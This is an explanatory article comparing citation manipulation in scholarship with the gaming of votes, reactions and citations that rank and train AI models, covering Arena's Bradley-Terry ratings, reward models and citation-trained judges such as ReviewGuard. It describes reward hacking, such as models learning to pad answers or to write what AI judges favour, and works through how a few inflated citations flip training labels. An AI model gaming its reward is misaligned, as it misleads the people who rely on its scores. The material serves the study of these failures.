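# Citation manipulation as a precedent for gaming the human feedback that ranks and trains AI

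## How citations, votes and reactions become rankings and training rewards

Citation manipulation is demanding, trading or manufacturing references in scholarly papers to raise a person's or journal's citation count. Normally, an author cites earlier work because the new paper relies on it or disputes it. Databases count these references, and universities, funding bodies and publishers treat the totals as evidence of quality. Citations therefore benefit whoever receives them, whether or not they help the reader, and some editors, reviewers and authors have learned to obtain citations that don't reflect anyone's judgement of the work.

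AI developers now depend on similar counts. People vote on which of two chatbot answers is better, and users press a thumbs-up or a heart. The totals help determine which model leads a public ranking and which behaviour the next round of training reinforces. Citations, votes, upvotes and heart reactions are all endorsement signals, meaning counted acts of approval used as evidence of quality.

### The Journal Impact Factor and the h-index

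The best-known citation measure for journals is the Journal Impact Factor (JIF). Clarivate, the company behind the Web of Science citation database, calculates it once a year for its Journal Citation Reports. The latest edition has metrics for 22,643 journals in 254 subject categories, according to Clarivate's *Advancing transparency and responsible journal evaluation* (2026). The formula, as Clarivate's *Journal Citation Reports Reference Guide* (2026) sets it out, is a fraction:

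JIF for 2025 = (citations made in 2025 to anything the journal published in 2023 and 2024) ÷ (articles and reviews the journal published in 2023 and 2024)

Suppose a journal published 150 articles and reviews in those two years, and publications from 2025 cited its output from that period 300 times. Its JIF is 300 ÷ 150, or 2.0. If the editors of a partner journal then arrange for 90 more citations, the JIF becomes 390 ÷ 150, or 2.6, although the first journal has published nothing new or better. A few review articles with long reference lists could contain all 90.

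How far an extra 0.6 in Journal Impact Factor (JIF) raises a journal's rank depends on how close the other journals in its category are. Clarivate illustrates its rankings with an invented category of ten journals whose JIFs run from 0.5 to 1.8. An extra 0.6 would lift the seventh-placed journal into a tie for second and move it from the third quartile to the first.

Manipulators can raise a JIF by inflating its numerator, which counts only citations to items the journal published in the previous two years. A 2025 citation to a 2019 paper does not affect the 2025 figure, so anyone trying to raise a JIF will ask for references to recent papers. The numerator includes citations to everything the journal published in those years, because Clarivate treats every reference as acknowledging influence, but the denominator counts only articles and reviews. Letters and editorials can therefore attract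 citations without enlarging the denominator. Editorials can also supply citations. One that cites thirty of the journal's own recent papers would add 0.2 to the JIF in the example above.

The usual measure for individual researchers is the h-index, which the physicist Jorge Hirsch proposed in 2005 in *An index to quantify an individual's scientific research output*. A researcher's h-index is the largest number h such that h of their papers have at least h citations each.

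A researcher whose five papers have been cited 10, 8, 5, 4 and 3 times has an h of 4, because four of the papers have at least four citations each. Another fifty citations to the most cited paper would not change h, but three more, one to the fourth paper and two to the fifth, would raise it to 5. Hirsch argued from the start that self-citation distorts h less than it distorts a total count, and added that scientists bent on inflating their h would naturally target papers just below the threshold.

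### What the numbers decide

Eugene Garfield and Irving Sher devised the Journal Impact Factor (JIF) to help choose journals for a new citation index, and librarians still use it to manage their collections. It was later used to judge people, a use Garfield thought unsuitable. For *Use of the Journal Impact Factor in academic review, promotion, and tenure* (2019), McKiernan, Schimanski and colleagues searched 864 documents from 129 universities in the United States and Canada. At 40% of the research-intensive universities, at least one document mentioned the JIF or a close equivalent. Of all the universities that mentioned it, 87% supported its use in at least one document and 63% linked it with quality. One institute at Loyola University multiplied a journal's JIF by the paper's own citation count to get an "Article Impact Factor", so inflating either number would help the candidate.

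Hirsch, by contrast, proposed his index with hiring, promotion and grants in mind. He suggested, "with large error bars", that an h of about 10 to 12 might be typical for tenure at a major research university and about 18 for a full professorship, but he warned that a single number can give only a rough picture of anyone. *The h-index* (Fraumann and Mutz, 2021) describes it as a mainstream indicator in universities, research management and research policy.

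Citations are a real and widespread career incentive for researchers, but their importance varies a good deal from place to place. *Regional and institutional trends in assessment for academic promotion* (Lim, D’Ippoliti and colleagues, 2025) examined 532 policies for promotion to full professor, from 121 countries. An estimated 92% used some quantitative measure of research output, a category that includes patents and publication counts. Citations appeared in 33% of national policies and 26% of institutional ones. Written policies also don't show how much weight committees give to these numbers in practice.

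Fong and Wilhite (2017), in *Authorship and citation manipulation in academic research*, point out that rankings affect a journal's subscriptions and prestige, and that academics consult impact factors when they decide where to submit. They add that when one journal climbs, those that do nothing fall, so an editor who would rather not manipulate citations comes under pressure to do so to keep the journal's place.

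### Coercion, stacking and cartels

Three terms cover most of the abuses that matter here.

- **Coercive citation** is a demand by an editor or reviewer for added citations that serve the person or journal demanding them and fill no gap in the paper.
- **Citation stacking** is a concentration of citations from one journal, the donor, to another, the recipient, that lifts the recipient's JIF.
- A **citation cartel**, or citation ring, is a group of authors or journals that cite one another far more than their subject matter explains.

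The ninety citations in the worked example would be stacking. If the two journals regularly cited each other this way, they would form a small cartel. Stacking can also go one way. Mohasel Arjomandi (2026) notes in *Can open citation data detect citation stacking?* that Clarivate most often reports a large journal supplying citations to a small one. Authors also pad their reference lists without being asked, hoping to please an editor or a grant reviewer.

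Self-citation can be legitimate. A journal that specialises in a narrow subject will cite itself often because much of the relevant work appeared there. Chorus and Waltman (2016), in *A Large-Scale Analysis of Impact Factor Biased Journal Self-Citations*, give innocent reasons why such citations might cluster in the two years that count for the JIF. A reader may follow up a paper in the latest issue and submit the result to the same journal. An author with a finished manuscript may check the reference list for a journal that has recently published on the topic and submit there. New ideas also tend to circulate first in the community where they originated.

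The difference is why the citation was added, which a citation count does not record. Survey researchers have therefore looked at the wording of the request. In the survey that Chorus and Waltman used to check their measure, an editor's request counted as coercive if it gave no sign that the manuscript lacked attribution, named no particular articles, authors or body of work, and pointed only to the editor's own journal. This strict test would miss a reviewer who lists five of their own irrelevant papers by title. Reviewers' requests are also hard to judge. *Are peer reviewers influenced by their work being cited?* notes that reviewers should be experts on the subject, and that some of their suggestions to cite their own work will be appropriate.

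### How Arena turns votes into a ranking

Arena, a public website that opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and later went by LMArena, is the closest thing to a citation index for AI models. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site reveals the models' names only after the vote, and votes on named models do not count towards the official rankings. Visitors may vote as often as they like. They can also declare a tie, which is recorded as one win for each model, or abstain, which leaves the record unchanged.

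Simply averaging each model's wins would be unfair, since a model that happened to meet weak opponents would look strong. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, give this as the reason for using Bradley-Terry scores, which take account of the strength of the opposition. The method assigns every model a rating and assumes that the gap between two ratings fixes the odds that one beats the other. Software then searches for the set of ratings under which the votes actually cast are most probable. In the form that Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, write down, with A and B standing for the two ratings, the expected share of votes for the first model is:

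Win rate of A over B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B − A) ÷ 400))

Equal ratings give an expected win rate of 50%. A 10-point lead raises it to 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−0.025)), or about 51.4%, which is fourteen more wins per thousand votes than an even split. A 100-point lead gives 64%, and a 400-point lead gives about 91%.

Real rating gaps near the top can be very small. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the announcement of the site's open-source ranking software, includes a sample table of ten models from 2025. The first-place model is rated 1124 and the tenth 1061, so the leader should win about 59% of votes between them. The models in fourth to eighth place are within roughly 8 points of one another, with overlapping margins of error, so the fourth should win only about 51% of votes against the eighth.

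The software fits all the ratings together, so a new vote between models A and B can also move the rating of model C. If C has often played A, the vote changes the estimate of how strong C's opposition was. Min and colleagues point out that, given enough votes, a vote on any pair can affect the ranking of a model that took no part in the battle. Citation measures have no exact equivalent, although a journal can lose its place in a ranking when a rival's JIF rises.

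A high rank on Arena is good publicity, and developers use the site to improve their models. They submit unreleased models under codenames and use the response to decide which versions to take forward. Arena also shares conversations with them, stripped of identifying details, so a vote that affects a model's published rank can end up in the material that trains its successor. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the site's data by spring 2025.

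### How feedback trains a model

Training on human feedback usually starts with a model that can already answer questions fairly well. The developer has it write two answers to the same prompt and asks a person which is better. Many thousands of these comparisons produce preference data, a record of which AI outputs people chose or approved.

People cannot judge every answer that a model produces during training, so the developer fits a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, the reward. The usual fitting rule is again Bradley-Terry, applied to individual answers instead of whole models. The larger the gap between two answers' rewards, the higher the predicted chance that a person would choose the one with the higher reward. On the usual scale, a gap of one point corresponds to a 73% chance. Arena's ratings cover only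 models that people have already compared, whereas a reward model can score an answer that no one has seen. Where the feedback is a thumbs-up on a single answer, the developer can fit the reward model to predict the chance of a thumbs-up.

In the optimisation step that follows, the AI writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the AI to make high-scoring answers more likely. Left unchecked, this tends to go wrong, because the reward model is only an approximation and is least reliable on answers unlike those that people judged. If voters preferred longer answers, the reward model may give points for length alone, and the AI will gradually learn to pad its answers. Raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage is called reward hacking.

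Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and train on the difference:

Training target = reward − β × log(probability of the answer under the new model ÷ its probability under the starting model)

The number β sets how strict the limit is. With β at 0.1, an answer that the new model is a hundred times as likely to give as the starting model was incurs a penalty of about 0.46, so training favors the change only if the reward rises by more than that. The penalty keeps the AI close to the kinds of answers that the reward model has some basis for scoring. It offers much weaker protection against false feedback in the preference data, because it limits how far training moves the model whether or not the people who gave the feedback were honest.

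### Where the feedback comes from

The approval used to rank and train AI comes from four different groups of people. Paid annotators compare answers, generally under written instructions, and the developer can check their work and stop hiring the careless ones. Public voters, such as Arena's visitors, choose their own prompts and apply their own standards. The site's operators want as many voters as possible, which makes it hard to know who the voters are or why they came.

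Ordinary users react to a chatbot's answers while using it for their own tasks. Someone who asked for help with a letter may press the thumbs-up because the letter was good, or because the chatbot flattered their first draft. Most of these reactions are to a single answer with no alternative shown beside it, and users who never press a button leave no record of their opinion.

The fourth source is existing records of approval, such as citations and forum upvotes, which people gave for their own purposes before anyone thought of training an AI on them. A developer can take two papers on similar subjects, treat the more cited one as the preferred example, and fit a reward model as before. This is called reinforcement learning from community feedback (RLCF), and it is attractive because a whole profession has already done the judging. Besides being a precedent for gaming feedback, citation manipulation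 directly affects RLCF that uses citations, because a coerced citation that stays in the database becomes a small error in the training data.

Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have something to gain from it, suggests that all four will have the same trouble. But a paid annotator, an anonymous visitor and a scholar who needs tenure are under very different pressures, and the people who would profit from a false endorsement do not have the same access to each of them. What happened to citations may therefore not predict what will happen to the signals that now rank and train AI.

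## The view that any rewarded endorsement count will be gamed

On this view, citations, votes and heart reactions will all be gamed, even if very different people give them, because the reward causes the gaming. The idea is older than AI feedback and did not begin with citations.

Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, put forward what is now called Goodhart's law in a 1975 paper on monetary policy. Central banks had found steady statistical relationships between the money supply and the rest of the economy, and they hoped to use them to guide policy. Goodhart warned that any such regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In *‘Improving ratings’*, a 1997 paper on the audit of British universities, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good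 measure."

The American psychologist Donald Campbell came to a similar conclusion in the 1970s from studying social programmes. Campbell's law is that the more officials rely on a number to make decisions, the more pressure people will be under to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it was meant to monitor. Some American cities, for example, judged their police by the share of crimes they solved. That share rose but justice got worse, because a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to old break-ins, probably including some that other people had committed.

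Campbell also noted that people in Chicago trusted the census more than the vote count, although elections had elaborate safeguards and the census had few. He thought they were right to, because jobs, money and power had always depended on the vote count, whereas politicians had until recently made little use of the census. If he was correct, safeguards may not make up for high stakes.

The historian Jerry Muller, in *The Tyranny of Metrics* (2018), calls the wider habit metric fixation, relying on a number instead of judgement and attaching rewards to that number. His version of Goodhart's law is that "anything that can be measured and rewarded will be gamed". He thinks numbers can still help professionals who use them to improve their own work, when pay and promotion don't depend on them.

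Mario Biagioli, a historian of science, applied the argument to citations in *Watch out for cheats in citation game* (2016), which opens, "All metrics of scientific evaluation are bound to be abused." Biagioli adds that the kind of cheating changes with the reward. When universities counted publications, researchers were tempted to invent data to publish more. Once universities count a paper's impact, researchers can instead manipulate things like its peer review and citations, even if the science is sound.

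### The argument step by step

Put together, these writers' case runs as follows.

1. A count tracks quality as long as nobody depends on it. A scholar with nothing to gain from a reference will usually cite the work that helped.
2. Because the count tracks quality, institutions begin to reward it with jobs, money or rank.
3. Adding to the count costs less than adding quality. A better paper may take another year, while an extra reference takes a line.
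4. People who refuse to play along fall behind those who do, because posts and places in a ranking are limited.

Gaming could spread beyond a few dishonest people because those who abstain face pressure to join in. Fong and Wilhite's reluctant editor is one example. *When university metrics backfire* (2026), from the British higher education think tank HEPI, describes the same pressure among academics, some of whom game the metrics in a "defensive" way, to survive in a demanding system. It also describes managers who game on behalf of a whole institution.

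The argument fails if cheats are caught often enough, or if the people who award the jobs consider more than the number. Muller writes "anything", but Campbell's law is a matter of degree. Campbell thought that a few indicators, including the census and the cost-of-living index, had stayed relatively free of distortion, and that researchers should find out why. Campbell also admitted that much of the early evidence was anecdotal. Citations allow a better test, because the databases hold decades of references from before and after the rewards grew.

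### Self-citation inside the impact-factor window

Only references to a journal's papers from the previous two years raise its Journal Impact Factor (JIF), and Chorus and Waltman built a ratio that exploits this. For 2015 it is:

Ratio = (the journal's own share of citations to its 2013–2014 papers) ÷ (the journal's own share of citations to its 2008–2012 papers)

The "own share" is the proportion of those citations, all made in 2015, that came from the journal itself. Suppose a journal's 2013–2014 papers received 200 citations, 42 of them (21%) from the journal itself, and its 2008–2012 papers received 600, 90 of them (15%) from the journal. The ratio is 21 ÷ 15, or 1.4. If the editor persuades authors to add 30 references to the recent papers, 72 of 230 citations (31%) come from the journal, and the ratio rises to about 2.1. A specialist journal that cites itself heavily in every period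 will not stand out, because its own share is high in both the numerator and the denominator.

Chorus and Waltman calculated the ratio for journals in the sciences and social sciences from 1987 to 2015. They left out the arts and humanities, whose journals have no impact factor, and any journal that cited its own papers from the previous seven years fewer than 50 times.

| Year | Journals | Average ratio | Ratio above 2 | Ratio above 3 |
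|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 1,520 | 1.47 | 12.6% | 2.3% |
| 1995 | 1,851 | 1.44 | 10.9% | 2.2% |
| 2004 | 2,686 | 1.41 | 10.8% | 2.5% |
| 2010 | 3,590 | 1.57 | 16.7% | 4.1% |
| 2015 | 4,767 | 1.68 | 18.9% | 5.6% |

The ratios changed very little for most of two decades, then high ratios became much more common in the life, physical and social sciences. Innocent reasons for citing a journal's recent papers can explain why the average ratio was always above 1, but they can explain the rise only if they grew stronger after about 2004. Chorus and Waltman cannot exclude that, but they note that interest in the impact factor had been growing since the mid-1990s, so one would expect a response a few years later. The life sciences, whose journals publish the most editorials about the impact factor, also had the highest ratios.

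A possible weakness is that the number of journals more than tripled over the period, and the yearly figures do not separate new journals from those included throughout. But the number also grew by three-quarters between 1987 and 2004, when the average ratio drifted slightly downwards, so growth alone is a poor explanation.

Chorus and Waltman also checked whether high ratios were associated with misconduct. They examined 64 journals that at least two respondents to a survey of social scientists had accused of coercive citation. These journals' ratios averaged 1.93 in 2011, compared with 1.54 for all social science journals, and about a third were in the top tenth of the field. But the correlation between accusations and the ratio across the 64 journals was only 0.19, and two of the ten journals with the most accusations for their size had ratios below the field's median. The ratio is therefore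 much better evidence of a trend than of misconduct by any one editor.

The trend fits the argument well, but the impact factor gained importance gradually, and publishing changed in many other ways over the same years. A sudden change in rewards would test the argument better.

### Italy after 2011

A 2010 law reorganised Italy's universities, and in 2011 a new national agency began to assess research largely with formulas based on citation data. The reform also required anyone seeking a university post or a promotion to obtain a national qualification first. In the natural and life sciences and engineering, candidates had to pass a threshold on two of three measures: articles published, citations received and the h-index. The agency originally set each threshold at the median for people already in the rank, so a candidate for full professor had to outscore half of Italy's full professors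 on two of the measures before a committee of five referees would consider the application.

Candidates' citations of their own papers counted in full. A chemist who was a few citations short could make up the difference alone or with help from friends. The agency also recalculated the thresholds for every round, so inflated counts among candidates who had already passed could raise the thresholds for the next ones.

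Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich (2019), in *Citation gaming induced by bibliometric evaluation*, looked for the effect in the country's citations as a whole. They used a simple percentage that they call inwardness:

Inwardness = 100 × (citations to a country's papers from the same country ÷ all citations to that country's papers)

A country-level measure can pick up citation cartels whose members cite one another but rarely themselves, which a check on individual self-citation would miss. If the members all work in Italy, their exchanges raise Italy's inwardness. But inwardness also includes every honest citation of one Italian by another, so its level is weak evidence of gaming. Baccini and colleagues therefore looked for an abnormal change, and compared Italy with the other countries of the G10, a group of eleven rich economies despite its name.

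Italy's inwardness rose from 20.6% for papers published in 2000 to 30.7% for those published in 2016, moving it from sixth in the group to second, behind the United States. Nearly all of Italy's rise relative to the other countries came after 2008. Between 2000 and 2008, Italy gained 1.8 percentage points, while the other ten countries gained 1.2 on average. Between 2008 and 2016, Italy gained 8.3 points and the others averaged 3.6, with Germany's 5.5 the second-largest gain. Italy had the largest increase of the group in 23 of 27 research fields.

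The Italian line began to climb around 2010, slightly before the new rules could have had much effect. The rules could still explain the early rise, because each year's figure covers papers published that year, which continue to be cited in later years. A scientist who began to self-cite more in 2012 would mostly have cited papers from the previous few years, raising the figures for 2009, 2010 and 2011.

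### Could collaboration or specialisation explain it?

International collaboration raises inwardness even if nobody cheats. When an Italian and a French author write a paper together, a later citation from any French paper counts as domestic for Italy too, because the two papers have a country in common. Baccini and colleagues found no unusual rise in Italy's international collaboration. By the end of the period, Italy had the lowest rate of international collaboration among the European countries in the group and the highest inwardness, the opposite of what the objection predicts.

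Specialisation is harder to dismiss. If Italian researchers had moved into narrower subjects, they would have had fewer relevant papers to cite, and more of those would have been their own or their colleagues'. Baccini and colleagues concede that they have no direct evidence against this explanation, but they reply that the shift would have had to happen in most research fields at once, in Italy and not in comparable countries, just when the rules changed. This seems a good reply, although it shows only that specialisation is an unlikely explanation.

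A third objection is that nobody observed any gaming, since national totals cannot show that any particular scientist added a citation to win promotion. Baccini and colleagues answer that domestic citations are either a normal by-product of research or strategic, so if the normal kind did not grow abnormally, the strategic kind must have. This reasoning by elimination is only as good as its list of alternatives. But they also point to two more detailed studies of Italian researchers. Seeber and colleagues found, in four research areas, that scientists who needed the qualification significantly increased their self-citations after 2010. Scarpa and colleagues found an abnormal peak in self-citation among engineers in 2013, when the second round of the procedure took place. Neither study establishes motive, but the first did find the increase among the scientists with the most to gain.

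Baccini and colleagues also point out that citing behaviour changed in Italy even though its design followed advice that experts on research evaluation often give for protecting against gaming, which is to combine several indicators with human judgement. Italy had three indicators and a committee, but two of the indicators were built from the same citations, so a single trick could raise both.

### Fifty countries

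Baccini and Petrovich (2023), in *A global exploratory comparison of country self-citations 1996-2019*, extended the work to 50 countries and corrected a flaw in the earlier figures. The 2019 study had counted citations up to 2016 whatever a paper's age, so papers from 2000 had seventeen years to collect them and papers from 2016 had one. Because self-citations tend to arrive sooner than citations from outsiders, this inflated the share of self-citations for recent papers in every country. Part of Italy's ten-point rise must come from this flaw, so the gap that opened between Italy and its neighbours is safer evidence than the rise itself.

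When two calendar years of citations were counted for every paper, the domestic share fell over time in most countries, but Italy still diverged from the rest of the G10 from 2010. It also diverged on a stricter measure, which counts a citation only if the same person, working in the country, is an author of both papers. That measure excludes the French colleagues who complicated the earlier figure, so the result provides a second answer to the objection about collaboration. The stricter measure would also miss a cartel of people who never write together, which is why Baccini and Petrovich report both measures. The growth of Italian science did not account for the change either. In most countries the domestic share fell as the number of papers rose, whereas Italy's share was only loosely related to its output.

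Eleven other countries had abnormal trends on both measures: Colombia, Egypt, Indonesia, Iran, Malaysia, Pakistan, Romania, Russia, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Ukraine. All had introduced direct or indirect rewards for publications or citations. Malaysia's plan for its universities aimed to increase the percentage of staff with at least 100 citations, and Malaysia's self-citation rate began to rise in the following years. Pakistan paid researchers partly according to the citations they received. In 2017 Indonesia launched a national score that combined papers, citations and the h-index and affected grants, promotions and salaries. Several of its top scorers had cited themselves excessively or formed networks to cite one another.

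The pattern is striking, but Baccini and Petrovich found the unusual countries first and then searched those countries' policies for a cause. They did not examine the other 38 countries in the same detail, and rewards for publishing are common enough that such a search will often find them. They acknowledge that they cannot trace how a policy affects an author's choice of references.

Baccini and Petrovich found exceptions in Belgium, Croatia and Sweden, which use citation indicators to evaluate their universities but have no abnormal trend. They think the difference is how directly the reward reaches the individual. A Swedish professor's extra self-citation might slightly affect a formula that funds the whole university, while an Italian professor's could decide a promotion. If they are right, the claim that any rewarded count will be gamed is too strong. The evidence supports the narrower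 claim that people quickly change their behaviour when they can add to the count themselves and personally benefit from it.

### What a place on Arena is worth

AI votes also had low stakes in 2023, when Arena was a university research project. By 2025, major AI companies relied on the site to test and market their models, as Wiggers (2025) reported in *LM Arena, the organization behind popular AI leaderboards, lands $100M*. TechCrunch's *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks* describes the rankings as influencing funding, product launches and publicity across the industry.

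Neither report estimates how much first place is worth commercially, and this would be hard to do because a model that tops the ranking is usually a good model that would have sold well anyway. Developers' behavior is some guide to its value. In January 2026, LMArena (2026) announced that it had run more than 400 new model evaluations since the previous May, many of them on unreleased models. Companies would hardly take such care over which version to submit if the result did not matter to them.

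The site's valuation and revenue have also grown quickly. Investors valued it at $600 million in May 2025. In September it began selling AI companies and other businesses detailed analyses of how models perform with its users. Its valuation had nearly tripled to $1.7 billion by January 2026 (SiliconANGLE, 2026) and reached $3.1 billion by October, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Annualized revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) rose from $30 million in January to $100 million by the end of June. The company's chief executive cautions in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) that customers pay for what they use, so the income is not guaranteed to recur.

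These sums show what companies will pay for information drawn from the votes, not what they would pay for a better rank. They also show how much more depends on the votes now than in 2023. Selling evaluations to companies that it ranks gives Arena mixed incentives. It has a strong reason to keep cheats out, because its rankings are worth little if nobody believes them, but some of its best customers would like their own models to rank higher. Arena's founders maintain that the method is neutral and that a site where people bring their own questions is harder to game than a fixed test.

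Developers therefore have a reason to want more votes, and votes are easy to add because each takes seconds and Arena lets visitors cast as many as they like. But the ordinary visitor to Arena gains nothing when a model wins, whereas an Italian scientist could add a citation and personally gain a promotion. A developer that wanted extra votes would have to cast them itself or find other people to do it.

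## The view that community endorsement can teach AI good judgement

People who train AI on citations can accept that scholars game them, because even a partly corrupt count can contain a lot of information about which work is good. An AI that studies enough examples might learn to recognise good work for itself. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, using reinforcement learning from community feedback (RLCF) with citations as the feedback. They define scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose research ideas with the potential for long-term impact.

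Their argument borrows from the philosopher David Hume, who held that a standard of taste can emerge from the joint verdict of qualified judges. A paper's citations come from many researchers who decided, over several years, what to build on. A single expert's rating is a poor substitute because it depends more on the rater than on the paper. *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment* (2026) analysed expert ratings of published papers and found that differences between raters accounted for 25% of the variation in scores, while the papers and their journals together accounted for about 14%.

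Pooling many verdicts reduces this problem only for errors that the judges don't share. If a hundred authors cite a paper because the same editor told them to, adding up their citations does not cancel the error.

Citations are also free and exist for millions of papers. Developers have tried similar training on other kinds of approval that people had already given, including ratings of Community Notes (the corrections that users write on X) and heart reactions.

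### Training a judge to pick the more cited paper

Tong and colleagues began with 2.1 million papers posted up to the end of 2024 on arXiv, an online archive used mainly by physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists. They paired papers from the same subject category and a similar date, so they never compared an old physics paper with a new one on computer vision. They kept a pair only if the more cited paper led by at least 8 citations and by at least 30% of its own total. This left 720,341 pairs, 83% of them in physics.

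The judge is a language model that reads the titles, abstracts and dates of both papers, writes out its reasoning and picks one. It does not see the list of authors, the journal or the references. Its reward is as simple as possible:

Judge's reward = 1 if it picks the more cited paper, 0 if it picks the other

The model tries each pair eight times, and the training procedure compares the attempts. If six pick the more cited paper, training makes the reasoning in those six more likely and the reasoning in the other two less likely. If all eight get the same reward, the model learns nothing from that pair.

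In testing, the judge compared every pair twice, with the papers in opposite orders, and had to be right both times, so random guessing would score 25%. The table gives the results for the larger of the two main judges, which has 30 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

| Test | Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen papers from the same archive, by citations | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
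| Papers from 2025, by citations | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Submissions to the ICLR machine-learning conference, by reviewers' scores | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Papers by Altmetric score, a measure of online attention | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |
| Biology preprints, by citations | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 81.6% on the first test without this training, so a strong general model can already predict fairly well what gets cited.

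To check whether the model had memorized which papers became famous, Tong and colleagues looked separately at papers from September to December 2025, after the release of the model they started from. Accuracy still rose, from 69.6% to 81.4%. They also checked whether the judge had only learned which researchers or topics are popular. In one set of 541 pairs, both papers were linked to the same computer scientist and the same three months. In another set of 245 pairs, the two papers had titles and abstracts that were very similar in meaning. Across both sets and both main judges, accuracy rose by 8.3 to 11.8 percentage points.

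The conference result is the most relevant to gaming. Trading citations can't raise a reviewer's score, so a judge that had learned only who trades them would not have improved there. The test was easy, though, because the pairs came from the top and bottom tenths of each year's submissions, with a median gap of 6.1 points on a ten-point scale. It shows that the judge can tell very good papers from very bad ones, but not that it can choose between two decent ones.

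*Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides some independent evidence. Fan and colleagues tried to predict which research proposals individual quantum researchers would prefer, starting from several ready-made judges and adapting each to the researcher in the same way. After adaptation, the citation-trained judge scored 0.644, compared with 0.583 for a general-purpose judge, 0.667 for one that marks proposals against a rubric and 0.693 for their own method. With seven researchers and ten test pairs each, these gaps amount to a handful of choices, so the citation-trained judge looks useful but not obviously better than the alternatives. Some researchers also made opposite choices between the same proposals, and no average of a community's taste can be right for both.

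### Using the judge to reward new ideas

A new idea has no citations, so Tong and colleagues used a judge model instead of citations. A second model, the idea-writer, reads a published paper and proposes eight follow-ups, each as a title and abstract. The smaller of the two main judges, with 4 billion parameters, then compares all 28 pairs of ideas.

Idea's reward = number of rival ideas it beats ÷ (number of ideas in the group − 1)

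An idea that ranks above five of the seven others gets a reward of 5 ÷ 7, or about 0.71. The reward is relative, so the best of eight poor ideas can still get the full reward of 1.

After training on 4,000 papers, the larger idea-writer beat its untrained version on 81.5% of 200 test papers. However, much of that improvement did not depend on citations. When Tong and colleagues used a judge with no citation training to give the rewards, the idea-writer still won 73.0% of the time. Training the judge on citations therefore added 8.5 points, or 17 papers. It added 12.5 points when the starting papers came from later months.

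Three other AI models voted on which idea would be cited more, and the majority decided the winner. Tong and colleagues defend this panel on the grounds that it picks the more cited of two real papers 84.4% of the time. But the idea-writing model was trained to produce ideas that a similar judge would prefer, and the panel may be less accurate on text written to win its vote than on ordinary papers. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) found that AI judges of research ideas respond to writing style as well as content. In a pilot for *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), an AI judge treated the presence of a citation as a sign that an idea was unoriginal.

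In one published example, Google's Gemini 3 Pro preferred the trained model's proposal partly because it was "better-branded". Both the winning and losing abstracts reported improvements from experiments that nobody had run. The 81.5% is good evidence that the idea-writer learned what AI judges like. Nobody knows whether its ideas are better, and Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tried them out.

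### ReviewGuard

Rasool, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ReviewGuard*, apply citation rewards to peer review. Conferences sometimes reject papers that later become influential, and an AI trained to imitate reviewers will probably repeat their mistakes. ReviewGuard is a 7-billion-parameter model that first learns from existing reviews and then trains on the citations of accepted papers. It rates each paper from 1 to 10, and its reward depends on how close the rating comes to a target:

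Target = citations ÷ 5, up to a maximum of 10

Reward = 10 − 1.8 × (distance between rating and target) + 4 if the paper has more than 150 citations and the rating is at least 7

Rasool and colleagues tested ReviewGuard on papers that a conference had rejected and another venue later published. Among the 1,000 most cited of these, the rank correlation between ReviewGuard's ratings and citations was 0.776, compared with 0.492 for the human reviewers' ratings, where 1 would mean identical orders and 0 no relation. On all 2,365 such papers, ReviewGuard's correlation fell to 0.612. On the most cited accepted papers it was lower still, at 0.427, but the reviewers' correlation was 0.18.

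These comparisons are a little unfair to the reviewers, who were deciding whether to accept a paper, not forecasting its citations. ReviewGuard also rated 10.2% of the high-impact rejects 7 or higher, compared with 1.8% for reviewers, though it still missed about nine in ten. Some of that improvement may only reflect higher scoring in general, since its ratings of the 1,000 most cited rejects averaged almost a full point above the reviewers'.

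A little manipulation can change ReviewGuard's training target considerably. A paper with 20 citations has a target of 4, so a rating of 7 earns 10 − 1.8 × 3, or 4.6. If its authors arrange 15 more citations, the target becomes 7 and the same rating earns the full 10. The cap limits the damage for papers that already have 50 citations, but most papers have far fewer. Even among the 1,000 most cited rejected papers, those in the second-highest tenth averaged only 47.

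### What matching leaves in the data

Matching papers by field and date corrects for the fact that some fields cite much more than others and that older papers have had longer to collect citations. These matches don't correct for citations that somebody bought, traded or coerced. Two physics papers from the same month can match on both field and date even if one author belongs to a citation ring. Matching by author doesn't solve this either, because a researcher may use the ring to promote one of their papers and not another.

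The minimum gap offers some protection. Suppose one paper has 20 honest citations and another has 12. The gap is 8, or 40% of the larger total, so the pair enters the training data with the first paper preferred. To reverse the label, the second paper would need at least 17 extra citations, giving it 29 and a lead of 9, or 31%. With ten extra citations, the totals would be 20 and 22, and the pair would drop out of the data.

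Creating a false preference between two equal papers takes fewer added citations. If both have 12 citations, they are too close to form a pair. Adding eight citations to one of them creates a gap of 8, or 40% of the higher count, and the new pair becomes a training example that teaches the judge to prefer that paper.

Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of papers have inflated citation counts and that these papers appear in pairs as often as any others. The chance that neither paper in a pair has an inflated count would be 0.98 × 0.98, or 96.04%. About 4% of the 720,341 pairs, or roughly 28,500, would then include at least one paper with an inflated count.

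Many of those labels would still be correct, because the inflated paper would have won anyway. If half of them were wrong, 2% of all labels would be wrong.

### Random errors and errors with a pattern

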